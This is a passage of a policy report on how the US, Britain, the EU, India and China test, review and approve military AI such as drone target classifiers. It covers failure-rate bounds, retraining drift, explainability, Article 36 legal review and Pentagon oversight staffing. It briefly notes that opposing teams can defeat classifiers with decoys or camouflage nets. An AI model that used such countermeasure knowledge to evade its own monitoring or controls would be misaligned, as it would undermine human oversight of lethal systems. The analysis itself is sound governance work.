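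| The risk of unintended engagements is at an acceptable level | Bound the failure rate with repeated trials | Which rate is acceptable |

The directive lists decoys, jamming and other enemy countermeasures as causes of failure, so a supplier cannot excuse a bad result by blaming the opposing team. That team should report how long it took to beat the system as well as how often it succeeded. If it needed two days to find a net that hid tanks from the classifier, commanders would have a rough idea of how soon an enemy could do the same, though an enemy with a captured drone might need less time.

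A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive does not define "substantially". Suppose the supplier retrains the armed drone's network every week, and each version disagrees with the one before on 1 per cent of a fixed set of pictures. No single update looks substantial, but after 52 updates the network could disagree with the approved version on up to 52 per cent of the pictures. The actual figure would probably be lower, because some changes would cancel out. Testers can measure it by comparing each new version with the approved one instead of the previous week's.

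The directive's most relevant requirement for black boxes is that a weapon's technology and data be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A strict reading would exclude most neural networks, but the directive does not require one. It leaves "relevant personnel" undefined, so a supplier could argue that its own engineers understand the training process well enough. The word "explainable" is also missing from the list of what the three officials must verify before fielding. That list includes controls that trained operators readily understand, and consistency with the department's AI principles, one of which calls for an "appropriate understanding" of the technology.

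An authority could test compliance with the clause by showing operators 200 stored pictures and asking them to predict which ones the classifier will get wrong. If they did no better than chance, it would be hard to argue that the system had been explained to them.

### The missing failure rate

The directive requires weapons to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. It gives no numerical value for an acceptable level, but it instructs the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

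There are reasons not to set a single limit on the rate of unintended engagements in a directive. An acceptable rate for a weapon that attacks ships on the open sea may be far too high for one that attacks vehicles in a town. A strict limit would also be hard to confirm by testing. If a programme fires 30 live weapons without an unintended engagement, the 3/n bound supports only the claim that the rate is at most about one in ten. A claim of one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 faultless engagements, nearly all of which would have to be simulated. Even that rate would mean about 13 unintended engagements over the 13,000 strikes of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

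The department can still require each programme to state its own limit before testing starts. Otherwise, officials can decide after seeing the results that whatever the weapon achieved was acceptable.

The directive refers programmes to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general standard for system safety, which does give example probabilities for accidents. For software, the standard replaces probability with a level of rigour that depends on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill people without anyone being able to intervene gets the highest level, which includes analysis of its requirements, design and code as well as intensive safety testing. Code analysis reveals little about a neural network, so most of the evidence that it is safe has to come from testing.

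### The ordered rewrite and the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a yearly review because AI capabilities change rapidly. The deadline fell by the end of September. No updated text was known to be public in early December, so suppliers still have only the 2023 version to work from.

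The memorandum also affects who judges the evidence. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Commanders know best what a mission needs, but they also have the strongest reason to accept weak evidence when they want a system quickly. Airworthiness rules deal with the same problem by requiring an independent assessor.

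Congress may add its own requirements. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would write the existing review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by memo. Operators would need ways to supervise and stop a weapon. The department would have to keep "records of target selection data and logic" and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

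The armed drone's data (the picture, the score, the time and a hash of the weights) are easy to record, but its logic is harder. A decision tree could store the branch it followed, but a neural network's logic is its weights, so a supplier might comply by saving a file that nobody can interpret, or by attaching a post-hoc explanation that may be wrong. A duty to keep everything needed to replay the decision would be clearer. The repository would also need to record how often units used each system, because ten failures in 50 attacks and ten in 5,000 call for different responses.

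These duties were not law in early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only the committee had passed the Senate's. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The headings of its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include changes to a faster test pathway but no duty to record target-selection logic. Such a duty could still appear in a later title, where defence bills often put AI policy. An earlier law, the 2026 defence act, already ordered a standardised framework for assessing the AI models that the department uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

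### Britain, the European Union and civil aviation

Britain's rule is broader than the US directive because it covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it would apply to an unarmed drone that labels buses. The Ministry of Defence published the rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the organisation and requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

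JSP 936 implements principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including the principle that relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The 2022 policy accepts that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and requires that the ministry be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it. An official could therefore approve an opaque classifier based on its test record. Whether this requirement is a safeguard depends on how much evidence the official requires.

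The European Union's AI Act sets strict rules for many high-risk civilian uses of AI, but it excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the drone's classifier to a border police force as well as an army has to make the police version comply with the Act. The army could ask for the documents that the supplier prepared for the police, but they would contain no evidence about camouflage or decoys.

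For purely military systems, the European Defence Agency's guide to trustworthy AI offers non-binding advice on matters such as version records. Each member state decides what evidence to demand, so two European armies could approve the same drone on different grounds.

Civil aviation is closest to having testable rules for neural networks. ED-324, still a draft in late 2026, sets objectives for how developers collect data, train a model and verify it, and these are more demanding where a malfunction would be worse. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its own proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates AI that developers freeze before use from AI that continues to learn in operation, and starts with the frozen kind. A military authority could borrow these methods for the network that steers the drone. They would help less with the classifier, since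 civil standards do not cover decisions about whom to bomb, which its labels might influence. Civil regulators are further still from accepting an agent that keeps a memory.

### India and China

In October 2024, India's defence ministry launched *Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (ETAI), a framework specifically for evaluating military AI. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. They overlap considerably with those in Western documents. The main difficulty is turning a principle like transparency into a test that a model can fail.

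China's best-known document on military AI covers which weapons states should ban, not what evidence they need to approve the rest. The 2022 paper, written for UN talks, described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond human expectations. Many commentators read the paper as requiring all five features, in which case adding an off switch would take a weapon out of the category. Testers could easily check the off switch, but that check would not show how often the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank. China has published far less about how its own forces test and approve AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether its practice is stricter than its diplomatic position.

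### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to every new weapon, with or without AI. A state that studies, develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Military lawyers usually check first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users could direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and another before fielding.

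Article 36 prescribes no method of review, and states do not have to publish their findings. It is also unsettled whether software that only suggests targets counts as a weapon or as a "means or method of warfare". If a state decides it does not, Article 36 does not require a legal review of a classifier, even if analysts rely on its labels to choose targets.

Lawyers and scientists disagree about whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how a model reaches its answers. One side argues that a classifier should pass if it makes few enough mistakes in realistic trials. They compare AI with ordinary weapons such as guided bombs, which lawyers assess by how far from the aim point they tend to land. Human soldiers also make decisions that nobody can fully explain, and the law judges them on what they do and what they could reasonably have known.

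Since 2021, the ICRC has taken a stricter position, urging states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A lawyer reviewing a weapon has to consider how it will be used, but test results cover only the circumstances of the test.

Suppose two classifiers each label 3,000 test vehicles without a mistake, but one recognises military vehicles by the shape of the turret and the other by the dirt roads around them. In a province with few paved roads, the second would endanger almost every bus. A lawyer who knew what each classifier relied on would approve only the first for use there.

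Engineers can predict how a bomb will perform at a height between two that they tested, but they cannot interpolate like that for a neural network. A lawyer reviewing the network therefore lacks a basis for predicting how it will behave in untested cases. An explanation helps only if it provides that basis, and many saliency maps would not. Test results alone could justify a narrow approval, perhaps for attacks on unconcealed tanks in open desert by day, with a monitor that enforces the area and the hours, but not an approval for attacks on "military vehicles" anywhere.

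Retraining makes legal review harder. The US directive requires legal reviews of modified weapons as well as new ones, but a lawyer cannot repeat a full review every week. One solution is to approve limits within which the supplier may change the network, and to require a new review when a test result falls outside them.

### The people who do the work

In the United States, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issues guidance on responsible AI, and the armed services and agencies carry it out. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has been under the under secretary for research and engineering. GAO reports that the Defense Department had identified 378 AI use cases by February 2026, though officials thought the true number was probably higher.

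*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, or one person for every 126 known use cases. The division does not have to approve each use case, but the services depend on it for guidance and tools. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* adds that officials thought the vacancies were unlikely to be filled during a restructuring. In April 2026 the department's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI as unfinished.

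The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped to solve. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. As EconoTimes relates, nine had established or begun to establish oversight bodies. The answers about particular systems were less reassuring:

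- Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's responsible-AI tenets.
- Four said that their offices had not identified operational risks.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while seven said that someone would.

Ten cases are too few to represent all 378, and the survey dates from the summer of 2025, although GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026. Some of the systems may also have been too early in development to have a monitoring plan. Still, a team that has not identified any risks can put only its test scores in an assurance case.

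Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent said industry partners' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A Marine Corps respondent said that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive systems run. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs.

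The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the tests were good enough. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to drop functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff, leaving it with 46 posts, about half its previous number. A June 2026 GAO report on the cuts put the number of programmes under its oversight at 173, or nearly four per post. Testing continues because each service has its own testers, but the cuts leave fewer people outside a programme who can say that its tests were too easy.

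### The Pentagon's case for speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. It sets a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. According to GAO's summary, responsible AI now also means using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. "Model objectivity" became a main criterion for buying models. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that in July the defence secretary ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. A spokesperson for the department's counter-drone task force told Vincent (2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*) that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat.

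This argument has substance. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first capability, up from 10 in 2019. An enemy can change its drones many times in 12 years. Delay can also kill, as it did at Dhahran, where the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after a Scud attack.

GAO also wants faster delivery, but it disputes that testing is the main obstacle. It says programmes often blame delays on problems found in tests when the underlying cause is a plan that was unrealistic from the start. It recommends bringing testers in while a programme is still choosing its strategy, testing in short cycles, and giving testers the developers' digital models. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, before GAO published its report,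 the defence secretary issued an order to modernise test infrastructure and reduce test oversight.

Some AI tests fit easily into 30 days. A computer can run a new classifier on every stored picture overnight, or give an agent thousands of practice tasks in a few days. It takes longer to collect pictures of a new camouflage net, run a trial against an opposing team and decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable. Those jobs need experienced people, so unless programmes skip the work, cutting test staff could slow the trustworthy approvals that the strategy calls for.

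The Senate committee's draft would give the operational test office the additional duty of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
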